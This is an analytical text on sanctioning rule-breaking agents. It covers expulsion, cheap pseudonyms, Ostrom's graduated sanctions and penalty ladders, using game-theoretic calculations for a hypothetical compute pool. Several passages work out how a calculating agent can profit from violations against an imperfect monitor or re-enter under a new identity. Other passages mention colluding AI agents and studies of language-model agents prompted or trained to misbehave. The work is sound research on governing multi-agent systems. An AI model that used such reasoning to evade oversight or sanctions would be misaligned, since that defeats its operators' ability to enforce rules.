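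As with reputation damage, the deterrent effect depends heavily on how patient the agent is. At δ = 0.99, membership is worth 495 credits from the next round on, and the threat of losing it deters violations even if the monitor catches only about one in fifty. At δ = 0.5, the threat fails even if the monitor catches every violation.

The threat of expulsion weakens quickly as an agent's alternatives improve. In the pool, it no longer deters an agent that could earn more than about 0.56 credits a round elsewhere. If a rival pool pays the full 5 credits, the agent loses nothing by moving there. Operators could restore the threat by sharing their lists of expelled agents, but one operator's mistake would then shut an honest agent out of every pool.

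Expulsion, like reputation damage, fails to deter an agent that is about to leave. A calculating agent that reasons backwards from its departure breaks the norm in each of its last nine rounds. It complies until then because expulsion would take away both its honest earnings and the profitable violations it has planned for the end. The operator could remove the problem by taking a 40-credit deposit, refunding it when an agent leaves and keeping it if the agent is expelled. The agent's remaining earnings shrink as the refund gets closer, but the combined loss from expulsion never falls below 40 credits.

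### Returning under a new identity

These calculations assume that an expelled agent stays out. If it can open a new account for *c* credits and carry on as before, it loses only *c*. The threat of expulsion then deters it only if 0.25 × *c* is at least 10, so a new account must cost at least 40 credits. At a cost of 20, an agent that exceeds its quota in every round and buys a new account after each expulsion still averages 10 credits a round, twice what an honest agent earns. Expulsion also fails to contain the agent, because it soon returns.

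Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculated what a community loses when new names are free. In each period of their model, players are paired at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each period a fraction α of the players leave, and the same number of newcomers replace them. Everybody can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it.

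If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by defecting for one period against anyone who has just defected. A defector can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer when new names are free. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any defection, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers pay dues. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability *q*. In a large population, a veteran then earns *q*(2 − α) more per period than a newcomer. Cheating gains a veteran 1, and the cheat is still in the game to pay new dues with probability 1 − α. Cheating therefore does not pay if

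(1 − α)(2 − α) *q* ≥ 1.

If a tenth of the players leave each period, *q* has to be about 0.58. A newcomer's first period is then worth −0.05 on average, while a veteran's is worth 1.06. The average payoff per period across all players is

1 − α / (2 − α),

which is 0.95 in this case, compared with 1 under permanent names. With a quarter of the players leaving each period, it falls to 0.86.

Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which veterans exploit newcomers. Veterans must always earn enough more than newcomers to make starting over unattractive. Exploiting newcomers creates this gap with the least waste, because the veteran receives part of what the newcomer loses. Letting newcomers start with low-stakes dealings, as many platforms do, wastes more.

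The monitor in the compute pool misses three out of four violations, so dues there would have to be much heavier. Every newcomer would have to work unpaid for 21 rounds, almost as long as the newcomers described earlier who started with a reputation score of 0.5. If the monitor caught every violation, three unpaid rounds would be enough.

An entry fee can deter players from cheating and re-entering, as dues do, but without any defection. If others receive the money, the fee itself wastes nothing. But the same fee can be too high for some entrants and too low for others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a tenth of the players leave each period, and wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to keep the wealthy from cheating and re-entering. A poor player can expect to earn only 10 over its entire stay, so it would not join.

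Their preferred solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks each applicant's identity and certifies one name per person for each community. Players cooperate only with certified names, so nobody gains by returning without one. To protect privacy, the intermediary signs the name without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so it knows that a person has a name but not which one. This restores full cooperation, except for mistakes, even if players differ in wealth.

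### Copied and modified agents

One identifier per person is a clear rule because people cannot be copied, but a developer can copy an AI agent, restart it or alter it slightly at almost no cost. Idowu and colleagues compare AI agents to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after its owners have replaced every plank. If a platform sanctions "Model A", the developer might deploy "Model A.1", with 1% of its parameters changed, and claim a clean record. There is no accepted standard for how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one.

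An operator could ban an account, a program or an owner. A banned account is easy to recognise, but its owner can easily replace it. If the operator bans one exact program, a trivial change evades the ban. If it bans all sufficiently similar programs, it may exclude innocent owners who use the same underlying model. Banning the owner avoids these problems if the operator can verify who owns each agent and the owner cannot register through somebody else.

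The best choice depends on the penalty's purpose. A penalty meant to deter has to affect whoever chooses the agent's behaviour and profits from it, usually the owner. If the aim is to contain violations, the penalty has to stop whatever produces them. Suppose an owner runs ten copies of a faulty agent and the operator expels only the one the monitor caught. The other nine continue to run with the same fault. The operator would do better to suspend all ten until the owner has repaired them, even though nine have no recorded violations.

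It can also be unclear which agent is responsible. Idowu and colleagues note that investigators can trace a human cartel's decisions to particular people, but that it is extremely difficult to identify which training episodes or network weights led artificial agents to collude. Expelling one of the colluders may then be arbitrary, and the owners may not have programmed them to collude.

### Exclusion by neighbours in a network

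A system without a central operator can still exclude agents if they depend on one another for access. *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement* (Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer, 2010) studies a network in which each agent has direct links only to its neighbours. To reach a partner farther away, an agent asks a neighbour for its contacts, then asks one of those contacts, and so on until it has a path to the partner. Every agent on the path can therefore help to exclude a violator.

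Agents can enforce the norm in four ways. "Avoiding" means refusing to deal with a known violator. "Blocking" means refusing to give it any contacts, and "protecting" means not passing it on as a contact to others. "Informing" means revealing a violation to the agents that relayed the encrypted message containing it. When the victim sends these agents the readable text, they encrypt it again and compare the result with the message they relayed. A victim therefore cannot invent a violation, although it could in many of the reputation systems described earlier.

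If all agents avoid known violators, a violator can break the norm at most once against every other agent, or 99 times in a network of 100. If all agents use all four measures, the limit is once per neighbour, because after each violation the violator can no longer use the neighbour through which it reached its victim. An agent with ten neighbours can commit at most ten violations.

In practice some agents will not enforce the norm, so Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues ran 552,960 simulations in which 10% to 50% of agents were enforcers. They measured the share of a violator's possible interactions that ended in a violation. Raising the proportion of enforcers from 10% to 50% lowered this rate by 17.8 percentage points. Protecting lowered it by 7.4 points on average, blocking by 3.1 and informing by only 0.3.

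Informing had so little effect because it also revealed the enforcers to violators, some of whom avoided any agent that had reported a violation and looked for victims elsewhere. It reduced the violation rate by 1.2 points in runs with fewer rounds than agents, because enforcers learned quickly whom to exclude, but increased the rate by 0.4 points in runs with more rounds than agents. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest sending reports only to selected agents on the path.

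The simulated violators broke the norm as often as they could and never reformed, so these figures measure containment rather than deterrence. The network was also fixed, whereas in an open system an excluded agent could form new links or return under a new identity. The paper suggests that agents be wary of new links and give no contacts to anyone who arrives through one until that agent has proved trustworthy.

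### Expulsion by vote

*Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005) tested expulsion on 128 students in groups of 16. In each of 15 periods, every member received 10 experimental dollars and chose how many to put into a group account. Each dollar in the account paid 20 cents to every member, or $3.20 in total. The contributor got back only 20 cents, so a selfish member would contribute nothing.

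In the expulsion version, members saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to remove others after every period except the last. If at least half the members voted against someone, that person spent the remaining periods in a second group, with only 5 dollars a period and no votes. Each successful vote cost the voter 25 experimental cents, or about one real cent.

Four groups played first without expulsion and then with it. Without expulsion, average contributions fell from 67% of the available money in the first period to 8% in the last. With expulsion, contributions in the original group started at 83% and reached almost 98% in period 12, and each group expelled an average of 4.5 members. The other four groups played the expulsion version twice, expelling an average of 2.25 members the first time and 1.25 the second. In periods 10 to 13 of their second game, everyone still in the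 original group contributed everything.

The voters expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest together. Votes that fell short of the half needed for expulsion served as warnings, and the more of them a member received, the more that member's contribution rose. Average earnings were higher than without expulsion, even counting the expelled members in the second group.

Contributions dropped sharply in the last period, when members no longer faced an expulsion vote. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that relying on the threat of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust one another. A follow-up, *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, allowed a single expulsion vote, after round 5. In one version, members could also vote after round 10 to punish those who remained, and this additional threat raised contributions in the rounds before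 that vote.

### The cost of losing a member

Many of the people the groups expelled had been contributing, and on average they had put in just over $6 in their final period in the original group. If they had continued, each remaining member would have received about $1.20 more per period, so the lost contributions cost the voters much more than the 25-cent charge. The groups still gained overall because the threat of expulsion made everybody else contribute more.

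The threat of expulsion is also harder to believe because the other agents would lose a member. Suppose an honest agent is worth 3 credits a round to the others because it shares the running costs, and each violation costs them 6. Expelling an agent benefits them only if it would otherwise break the norm in more than half of all rounds. If it would comply from now on, they lose 27 credits by expelling it. An agent that expects the others to reason this way after a violation has no reason to fear expulsion.

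Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) showed how self-interested members could make a threat of exclusion credible. In their model, one member's vote is enough to exclude another for one round, and casting a vote carries no penalty. Everybody defects in the last round, so the others lose nothing by excluding from it anyone who defected in the round before. This threat secures cooperation in the second-to-last round if a member would lose more from exclusion than it would gain by defecting. In earlier rounds the group does lose by excluding a productive member, but anyone who fails to vote against a defector faces exclusion too.

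The argument assumes that voting costs nothing. In the experiment by Cinyabuguma and colleagues, successful votes cost money, so members who cared only about their own earnings, and knew that the others did too, would never have expelled anybody. The students expelled people anyway, presumably because free riders annoyed them. Software agents that maximise their balances have no such motive. An operator can program the platform to expel violators automatically, so that nobody can reconsider the penalty after a violation. The program will also expel honest agents that the monitor has wrongly accused.

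Milder exclusion harms the group less. A dishonest auditor that loses its role can still do other work and share the running costs, and a suspended agent eventually returns. Whether it behaves better afterwards depends on the agent. In *Gossip and ostracism promote cooperation in groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) found that people who had been excluded from a group later cooperated about as much as people who had not. An agent with a persistent fault will behave exactly as before unless its owner repairs it, so the operator could readmit it on evidence of a repair rather than after a set time.

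## Graduated sanctions in the government of commons

An operator that can warn, fine, suspend and expel must decide which penalty to use first. The best-known argument for starting with a mild one comes from research on people who share pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals. Each of these is a commons, or common-pool resource, which means that it is difficult to keep users out and that the others cannot use whatever one user takes. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the milk but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so herders who consider only themselves will overgraze it. The compute pool resembles a commons, although its operator can shut agents out.

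Until the 1980s, many scholars presumed that users could not solve this problem themselves, and recommended government control or private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged that view in *Governing the Commons* (1990) with evidence from field studies. Her group had gathered references to nearly 5,000 cases and selected a much smaller set to code for the structure of the resource, the users' behaviour, their rules and the results. Ostrom compared failing systems with several that had lasted for generations, including alpine meadows in Switzerland, mountain forests in Japan and irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines.

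The lasting systems had very different rules, but Ostrom thought they shared eight more general "design principles", such as clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, and cheap ways to settle disputes. She called the list speculative and did not yet claim that any principle was necessary for success.

### The fifth principle

Under Ostrom's fifth principle, users who break the rules are likely to face "graduated sanctions (depending on the seriousness and context of the offense)". Other users, officials accountable to the users, or both impose these penalties. She found the initial penalties surprisingly low.

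One of her examples comes from Margaret McKean's research on three Japanese villages, which opened their common land for harvesting only on set days. Most of the villages hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs. When they caught an occasional offender, they might quietly demand some cash and sake for themselves. The offender also lost the illegal harvest and had to pay the village to get back any tools and horses. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on how serious the offence was and how willing the offender was to make amends. In the most serious cases, the village could ostracise or banish the offender.

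The penalty also depended on the circumstances. A detective in the village of Hirano once found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They believed that the headman had set the opening day too late and that they would lose their vegetable crops without the poles. They still had to pay, but with a donation to the village school instead of the usual sake.

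### Castellón's books of fines

Two surviving books of fines from Castellón in eastern Spain, dated 1443 and 1486, show how such a system worked. About a thousand households there took turns drawing water from shared canals. The first book records 441 fines and the second 499, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Attempts to get water illegally made up 42% of the offences, and the others involved harm such as flooding a road or wasting water.

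The rules allowed large fines, but offenders usually paid only a few pennies. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, economic conditions and probably the offender's means. Two-thirds of the people who paid a fine in a given year did so only once. A few offended repeatedly, and one man faced 13 accusations of theft in 1486.

Ostrom used the books to estimate how often farmers stole water. If each rotation took about two weeks, a thousand farmers had roughly 25,000 opportunities to steal a year. The books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those opportunities. The guards must have missed some, but even if they caught only one theft in four, like the monitor in the compute pool, the true rate was still only 3.2%.

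The books are good evidence of close monitoring and low fines, but weaker evidence that fines rose with repeated offences, since repetition is not among the factors Ostrom lists.

### Why small penalties might be enough

Fines of a few pennies could hardly outweigh the value of a crop, so they do not by themselves explain why farmers obeyed. Ostrom starts from what the political scientist Margaret Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance. Most taxpayers pay even when nobody directly forces them to, although the state can coerce those it catches evading. Levi argues that they are willing to pay as long as the taxes achieve their purpose and other people pay too. Ostrom suggests that users of a commons similarly commit themselves to its rules, except in dire emergencies, as long as the others do too.

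Such users need to know how many others comply, and they find out by monitoring, which often takes little effort. On a Spanish canal, the next farmer in line waits by his gate while his neighbour irrigates, so each deters the other from taking extra water. A user who catches a violator can also learn why he broke the rule. If the violator is normally reliable and acted out of desperation, the others may prefer a mild penalty, because they could be in the same position one day.

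Detection ends the violation and damages the violator's reputation. He also learns that anyone else who tried the same thing would probably be caught, so he becomes more confident that others comply. A heavy fine on someone with an unusual problem could instead make him resentful and less willing to obey. Ostrom expects users to reserve heavier penalties for repeat offenders, since others might follow their example.

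How much rule-breaking users will tolerate depends on the circumstances. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody in the village of Yamanaka was secretly cutting wood on the commons. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised with the offenders and believed the problem was temporary. The commons survived. In Shiwa, by contrast, a single breach of the dikes during a severe drought could have done great harm, so all the adult men patrolled together every night.

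Deterrence also explains some of this evidence more simply. Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, derive essentially the same deterrence condition used for the pool, and note that frequent monitoring allows smaller sanctions. Confiscating the harvest also took away the gain, so the penalty in the Japanese villages was larger than the sake alone.

Raising a fine may also achieve little when the monitors are users who decide for themselves how often to watch. Li, Liu and Tu discuss a game by Franz Weissing and Ostrom in which one farmer may steal water while the next decides whether to monitor. In a simplified version, the thief gains *B* and pays a fine *P* if the neighbour monitors and notices the theft. Monitoring costs the neighbour *C*, brings a reward *R* for catching a thief, and reveals a theft with probability μ. If *m* is the probability of monitoring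 and *s* the probability of theft, neither farmer can gain by changing his behaviour when

*m*μ*P* = *B* and *s*μ*R* = *C*.

The rate of theft is therefore *C* / (μ*R*), which does not depend on the fine. With *B* = 10, *C* = 2, *R* = 10 and μ = 1, the farmer steals in one turn in five whether the fine is 30 or 300. The higher fine only reduces how often the neighbour watches, from one turn in three to one in thirty. But if the neighbour receives a third of the fine, as accusers did in Castellón, raising the fine from 30 to 300 increases the reward from 10 to 100 and cuts the rate of theft from 20% to 2%.

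### Evidence from other commons

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. It coded 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the users had managed the resource successfully over the long term. Only 36 of the cases gave enough information to assess graduated sanctions.

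| | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions present | 13 | 7 |
| Graduated sanctions absent | 4 | 12 |

The success rate was 65% with graduated sanctions and 25% without them, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.019). The correlation between graduated sanctions and success was moderate, at 0.40. Success correlated more strongly, at 0.79, with having monitors who were users or answered to them, and 35 of the 38 cases fitted that principle.

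This comparison cannot show what graduation adds to a flat penalty, because a case without graduated sanctions may have had flat penalties or none. Well-run communities may also be better at designing penalties, so the penalties may not be the cause of their success. One study in the review, by Ghate and Nagendra, looked at three forest communities in Maharashtra, India. All three had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly.

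Some researchers doubt that sanctions are needed where social ties are strong. Cox and colleagues cite Frances Cleaver's work in Zimbabwe, where villagers sharing water preferred to spend time negotiating a consensus rather than impose penalties.

A historical study gives less support to the fifth principle. In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) coded the written rules of 24 long-lived commons, ten in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and seven in England. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rules carried a sanction, compared with 79% of the English ones. Graduated sanctions made up 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and none in England.

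The few graduated sanctions that existed sometimes rose with repeated offences. In 1621 the commoners of Exel set a fine of 6 stuivers for each sheep above a member's entitlement, and doubled it for a second offence. In Raalterwoold in 1806, anyone who collected manure from the common paid 2 gulden the first time, 6 the second, and 12 for third and later offences. Coevorden's rules of 1617 set a fine of one daalder for grazing unbranded animals, another daalder if the owner had not branded them eight days after a reminder, and confiscation after that.

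De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom suggested. They also think that commoners with more say over their own rules needed fewer sanctions, based on a comparison of English manorial courts with Dutch and Spanish assemblies, which gave commoners more control. But their category of graduated sanctions is narrower than Ostrom's principle. They separately counted penalties that varied with the circumstances or the offender's status as "differentiated", and these made up 27% in Spain. Some of these would satisfy Ostrom's principle, which covers context. Written rules can also differ from practice. In Castellón, the official tariff suggested higher fines than people were actually charged.

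### Laboratory experiments

Field studies cannot easily separate the effect of a penalty from the effect of the community using it. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992) tested sanctions in the laboratory. Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource, whose return fell as the group put more into it. In some versions, participants could pay a fee to fine one another.

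Groups whose members had 25 tokens each earned 21% of the maximum net return from the resource when they could neither communicate nor impose fines. Allowing fines raised this to 37%, but only 9% remained after subtracting the fees and fines. Groups that could discuss the problem once and then chose to adopt a system of fines earned 93%, or 90% after fees and fines. Groups that had the same choice and rejected fines earned 56%. Because groups chose for themselves, those that adopted fines may have been more cooperative to begin with. The size of a fine did not depend on the target's record, so the experiment supports sanctions that users agree on, rather than graduated ones in particular.

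*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) later compared graduated and strict sanctions directly. Participants in a similar game penalised one another under one of the two systems. In the graduated system, the severity of a penalty depended on the offender's history of violations. The experimenters imposed the system in some versions of the game, and the participants chose it in others. Graduated sanctions were more effective than strict ones in the long term, but the results only partially supported the idea that a chosen system works better than an imposed one.

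This is better evidence for graduated sanctions than the field studies, because it compares two kinds of penalty within the same game. But the participants were people, not artificial agents, and the result does not show whether they responded to the prospect of heavier penalties or to the leniency of the first one.

### Formal reasons for starting low

Mathematical models help separate these explanations. One reason for leniency is that users may break a rule by mistake, or only appear to break it. Grim trigger, the threat to stop cooperating permanently after any defection, makes no allowance for either case. If ten users each make one mistake in a hundred rounds on average, the chance that nobody makes one in 50 rounds is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so cooperation almost certainly collapses. Li, Liu and Tu contrast this fragility with graduated sanctions, which leave room to correct errors.

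Repetition also helps distinguish violators from compliant agents. Suppose the pool's monitor reports 25% of violations and wrongly reports a compliant agent in 5% of rounds. The table shows how likely each kind of agent is to collect a given number of reports within ten rounds.

| Reports in ten rounds | Agent that always complies | Agent that always exceeds its quota |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40% | 94% |
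| At least two | 9% | 76% |
| At least three | 1% | 47% |

An operator that suspended agents after one report would suspend two in five honest agents within ten rounds. If it waited for a third report, it would spare almost all of them, but more than half of the persistent violators would also escape suspension in those ten rounds.

Differences between users are a reason to make penalties rise with the seriousness of a violation. *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, by Iwasa and Lee (2013), makes this argument with a mathematical model. Suppose, for example, that agents in the pool can take up to 20 extra processors. Ordinary agents gain 1 credit from each extra processor, and agents with urgent work gain 2. The heaviest fine the operator can impose is 120 credits, which costs a violator 30 on average.

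If that fine applies to any excess, ordinary agents comply, because they could gain at most 20 credits. Urgent agents take all 20 processors and come out 10 credits ahead. If the operator instead charges slightly more than 4 credits per processor for an excess of up to 11, and 120 credits for any larger excess, ordinary agents still comply. Urgent agents then do best by taking 11 processors, which leaves them almost 11 credits ahead and nearly halves the excess. If all the agents were ordinary, both schemes would work equally well.

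A penalty can also rise with the number of simultaneous violators, as Ethereum's slashing penalty does. Suppose the pool's fine is 200 credits multiplied by the share of agents that exceed their quotas. Violating is profitable while that share is below 20%, because the fine is then less than 40 credits, and unprofitable above it. The pool therefore settles at about one violator in five. This suits a resource that can absorb a few violations but collapses if there are many, unlike the dikes at Shiwa, where even one breach was unacceptable.

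### The economic case against escalation

All these arguments depend on errors, differences between users, or a tolerable number of violations, and without them starting low is hard to justify. Suppose the pool's monitor makes no false reports, and the operator answers a first recorded violation with a warning and every later one with a fine just above 40 credits. A calculating agent complies after the warning, so its membership is worth 50 credits from that point. Before the warning, it is in the same position as an agent facing the permanent hard cap described earlier, for which exceeding the quota was worth 80.8 credits. It therefore exceeds the quota until the monitor catches it, which takes four violations on average.

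A larger fine for the second offence, even one of 4,000 credits, would not deter the first violation, because the agent never intends to pay it. Replacing the warning with a fine below 40 credits would not work either, because the first violation would still be profitable. A flat fine just above 40 credits would prevent all the violations, so no agent would have to pay it.

The calculation changes if the agent expects occasional urgent jobs that are worth paying the full fine for. Even a warning then costs the agent money, because having a record raises the fine for its next violation.

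Economists have found it difficult to derive escalating penalties from Becker's framework. In *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (1991), Polinsky and Rubinfeld considered people who can commit up to two offences, and distinguished four cases by how much people gain from offending. In one case it may be best to fine repeat offenders more heavily, in another less heavily, and in the other two the best fine is the same for both offences. Whether fines should rise depends on what a first offence reveals about the offender.

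Some agents break rules because they lack correct information about them. If an agent exceeds its quota because its owner misread the documentation, a warning corrects the fault as well as a fine would, without driving a useful member away.

### Conditions that software agents may lack

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) proposes using Ostrom's principles to govern firms that employ AI agents alongside people. It models people and AI agents separately because they may face different selection pressures and constraints. Ostrom's explanation of why small penalties work depends on several conditions that villagers usually meet but software agents may not.

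The users in Ostrom's cases comply more readily when others do. A calculating agent in the pool gains 10 credits from exceeding its quota however many others comply, so evidence of their compliance doesn't change its choice. It also doesn't resent heavy fines, which removes one of Ostrom's reasons for avoiding them, although its owner may resent them.

Village monitors knew the offender and could often tell whether he had broken a rule out of desperation or greed. A platform's logs record how many processors an agent used, but seldom why it used them. If the operator excuses emergencies, agents have a reason to report false ones. The operator could ask for evidence, but checking it would make monitoring more work. On the Spanish canals, monitoring took little extra work because farmers could largely do it while they waited for water.

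A mild penalty also works only if the offender can change its behavior. A farmer remembers a fine and the embarrassment it caused, but many software agents, as Johnson pointed out, keep no memory between interactions. Users of a commons could also usually help change the rules, whereas in an open software system the operator typically writes the norms and the agents' owners accept them on joining.

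Finally, the users of a lasting commons were a known group. In the Japanese villages, a household could not divide into two without the village's permission. If an agent can open a new account, its next offence is treated as a first offence again. In the pool with a free warning, a calculating agent that has just been warned will do better to open a new account than to comply, if the account costs less than about 31 credits.

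## Penalty ladders in agent systems

A software platform needs penalties that a program can apply to thousands of agents, so the operator can't decide each one on the spot, as a village detective could. The operator has to specify in advance the order of penalties, what moves an agent up the ladder, and how it moves back down.

### A ladder as a state machine

A penalty ladder can be described as a state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Each state is a rung, such as "warned" or "suspended", that determines what the agent owes and what it may do. An agent usually moves up when a violation is recorded, and a serious violation may move it up several rungs at once. It can move back down when a state with a fixed duration, such as a suspension, ends, or when old violations stop counting under a decay rule. Other ways down require the agent or its owner to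 act, for instance by repairing a fault or winning an appeal.

When warnings arrive slowly, an agent can incur a fine before its owner sees the first one. Suppose the operator of the compute pool reviews its logs every ten rounds, and a faulty agent has exceeded its quota in all ten. At a detection probability of 0.25, the monitor will have recorded 2.5 violations on average. If each violation counts as a separate step, the agent may already owe a fine. The operator can prevent this by treating all violations recorded before a notice as a single step.

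Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, made an early attempt to write Ostrom's principles in a form that a computer can execute. They translated six of the eight, including graduated sanctions, into the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a list of dated events. Its rules state which actions give a property a new value, and under what conditions. A few rungs of a ladder for the pool would look like this in similar notation:

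```
violation(A) initiates rung(A) = warned at T     // first record
  <- rung(A) = clear holdsAt T.

violation(A) initiates rung(A) = fined_20 at T   // second record
  <- rung(A) = warned holdsAt T.

clean_20(A) initiates rung(A) = clear at T       // 20 clean rounds
  <- rung(A) = warned holdsAt T.                 // cancel a warning
```

Anyone with the rules and the log of events can recompute an agent's rung and check that the operator has applied the ladder correctly.

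The agents in Pitt and colleagues' system share a resource and run their own institution. A gatekeeper admits members, a monitor can remove them, and a head allocates the resource and appoints the other two. The rules for exclusion can change, so that either a jury of members or a single agent decides. In simulations, Ostrom's principles helped institutions last and keep their members. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for enduring institutions of this kind. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one testbed, which had no outside authority to challenge the members' right to govern themselves and left out the principle of nested institutions.

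*AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether language-model agents follow procedures when they use software tools, uses a very short ladder in which each rule has one of four levels of severity. At the mildest level, the framework logs a warning and lets the agent continue. At the next, it refuses the tool call and warns the agent, but executes the call if the agent immediately repeats it exactly. A "soft block" refuses the call and ends the run after a set number of blocked attempts, while a "hard stop" ends the run at once. The main experiments did not use the hard-stop level. Idowu and colleagues suggest rejecting a collusive output and making the agent produce a new one under stricter constraints, which could serve as another low rung.

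### What the low rungs cost a violator

Suppose the pool's operator responds to an agent's first recorded violation with a warning, the second with a fine of 20 credits, the third with a fine of 40, and the fourth with expulsion. Records never expire, and the agent knows the ladder and the detection probability. Working down from the top rung gives the agent's best plan. Let *V*ₙ be the value of membership to an agent with *n* recorded violations.

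An agent with three records is expelled if it gets a fourth. Complying is worth 50 credits to this agent, while exceeding the quota once and then complying is worth 15 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 50 = 48.75. The agent therefore complies, and *V*₃ = 50.

With two records, an agent gains 10 credits from a violation and faces an expected fine of 0.25 × 40 = 10. Moving up a rung costs it nothing more, because it would comply there anyway. The agent is therefore indifferent between violating and complying, so we assume it complies and *V*₂ = 50.

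With one record, the expected fine is only 5 credits, so the agent violates the norm until the monitor catches it again:

*V*₁ = 15 − 5 + 0.9 × (0.75 *V*₁ + 0.25 × 50), which gives *V*₁ ≈ 65.4.

With a clean record, the agent risks only a warning:

*V*₀ = 15 + 0.9 × (0.75 *V*₀ + 0.25 × 65.4), which gives *V*₀ ≈ 91.4.

The agent therefore exceeds its quota until the monitor has caught it twice, which takes eight violations on average, and complies from then on. This plan is worth about 91 credits, compared with 50 for complying from the start.

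The agent stopped after an average of four violations when a fine above 40 credits directly followed the warning, so the extra low rung doubles the number of violations. After its second detection, the agent would also pay up to 41 credits (the difference between 91 and 50) for a new account with a clean record.

Harré works through a similar ladder in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs are years in jail. Two cooperators serve one year each, and two defectors serve two years each. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three years. The institution adds λ*k* years to a defector's sentence, where *k* is the number of times that player has defected before and λ sets the severity. Without the penalty, defecting shortens a player's sentence by a year whatever the other player does, so it no longer benefits the player once λ*k* exceeds 1. If λ is 0.4, a player benefits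 from only the first three defections.

With λ set at 20 credits, the same formula gives penalties of 0, 20 and 40, the first three rungs of the pool's ladder. Harré expects forward-looking agents, especially AI systems, to avoid building up penalties even if early violations are punished only lightly. The agent in the pool looks ahead as far as possible but still commits eight violations. Harré's prediction better fits the agent with occasional urgent jobs, because that agent plans further violations.

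### Accidents and immediate expulsion

If low rungs invite violations, the operator could remove them and expel an agent at its first recorded violation. With no accidents, this is just enough to deter the agent. But suppose that an agent trying to comply still exceeds its quota by accident with probability ε in each round, perhaps because a job gets stuck in a loop. The accident earns it nothing extra, and the monitor notices it a quarter of the time. The value of honest membership is then

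*V* = 5 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.25ε)).

A deliberate violation raises the chance of expulsion in that round from 0.25ε to 0.25. Its expected cost is therefore

0.9 × 0.25 × (1 − ε) × *V*,

which must be at least 10 credits to deter.

| Accident rate ε | Value of honest membership | Expected cost of a deliberate violation | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | 11.25 | Yes |
| 2% | 47.8 | 10.55 | Yes |
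| 4% | 45.9 | 9.91 | No |

Deterrence fails once the accident rate exceeds about 3.7%. An accident can end an agent's membership at any time, so membership is worth less and the threat of losing it deters less. Avoiding deliberate violations also protects the agent less, because it might lose its membership through an accident anyway.

Even at 2%, where the threat still works, expulsion on the first record is very wasteful. An honest agent has a 0.5% chance of expulsion in each round, so 39% of honest agents are gone within 100 rounds. Under the ladder, an agent is expelled only after four records, which happens to about 0.2% of honest agents in that time.

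The table compares these two policies with two flat penalties at an accident rate of 2%. The ladder's larger fine is 41 credits instead of 40 because 40 is slightly too low to deter when some violations are accidental.

| Response to recorded violations | Deliberate violations by a calculating agent | Effect of accidents on an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expulsion at the first | None | 39% chance of expulsion within 100 rounds |
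| Warning, fine of 20, fine of 41, expulsion | About eight, then none | 0.2% chance of expulsion within 100 rounds, and occasional fines |
| Suspension for 28 rounds each time | None | Loses about 12% of its rounds |
| Fine of 41 each time | None | Pays 0.2 credits a round on average |

The flat fine is clearly best if agents can pay it and the operator knows what they gain from a violation. An operator that cannot collect fines could use the flat suspension, but honest agents would lose much more than under the fine. A warning makes sense as the first response if most first violations are accidents or misunderstandings, and if the system can tolerate several violations by each agent that exploits the warning. If neither is true, the first penalty should be severe enough to deter violations, and the higher rungs can contain agents that keep committing them.

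If records never expired, an honest agent in the pool would eventually reach the top of the ladder through accidents alone, after 800 rounds on average. Letting records expire prevents most such expulsions, but it also lets the calculating agent return to the rungs with light penalties. If 20 rounds without a recorded violation clear an agent's record, the calculating agent exceeds its quota for about eight rounds, complies for 20, and starts again. It breaks the norm in 29% of rounds indefinitely. If clearing a record takes 100 rounds, that share drops to about 7%.

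### Escalating penalties for false reports

Ye and Steinhardt tested mild, severe and escalating penalties on language-model agents that could report one another's violations. The agents competed at marketing products on social media, answering users' requests, or fishing a shared lake. Half of them behaved badly because they had been trained on unrelated bad material or because their prompts encouraged bad behavior. A small language model checked the reports, and the system removed any agent with a confirmed violation.

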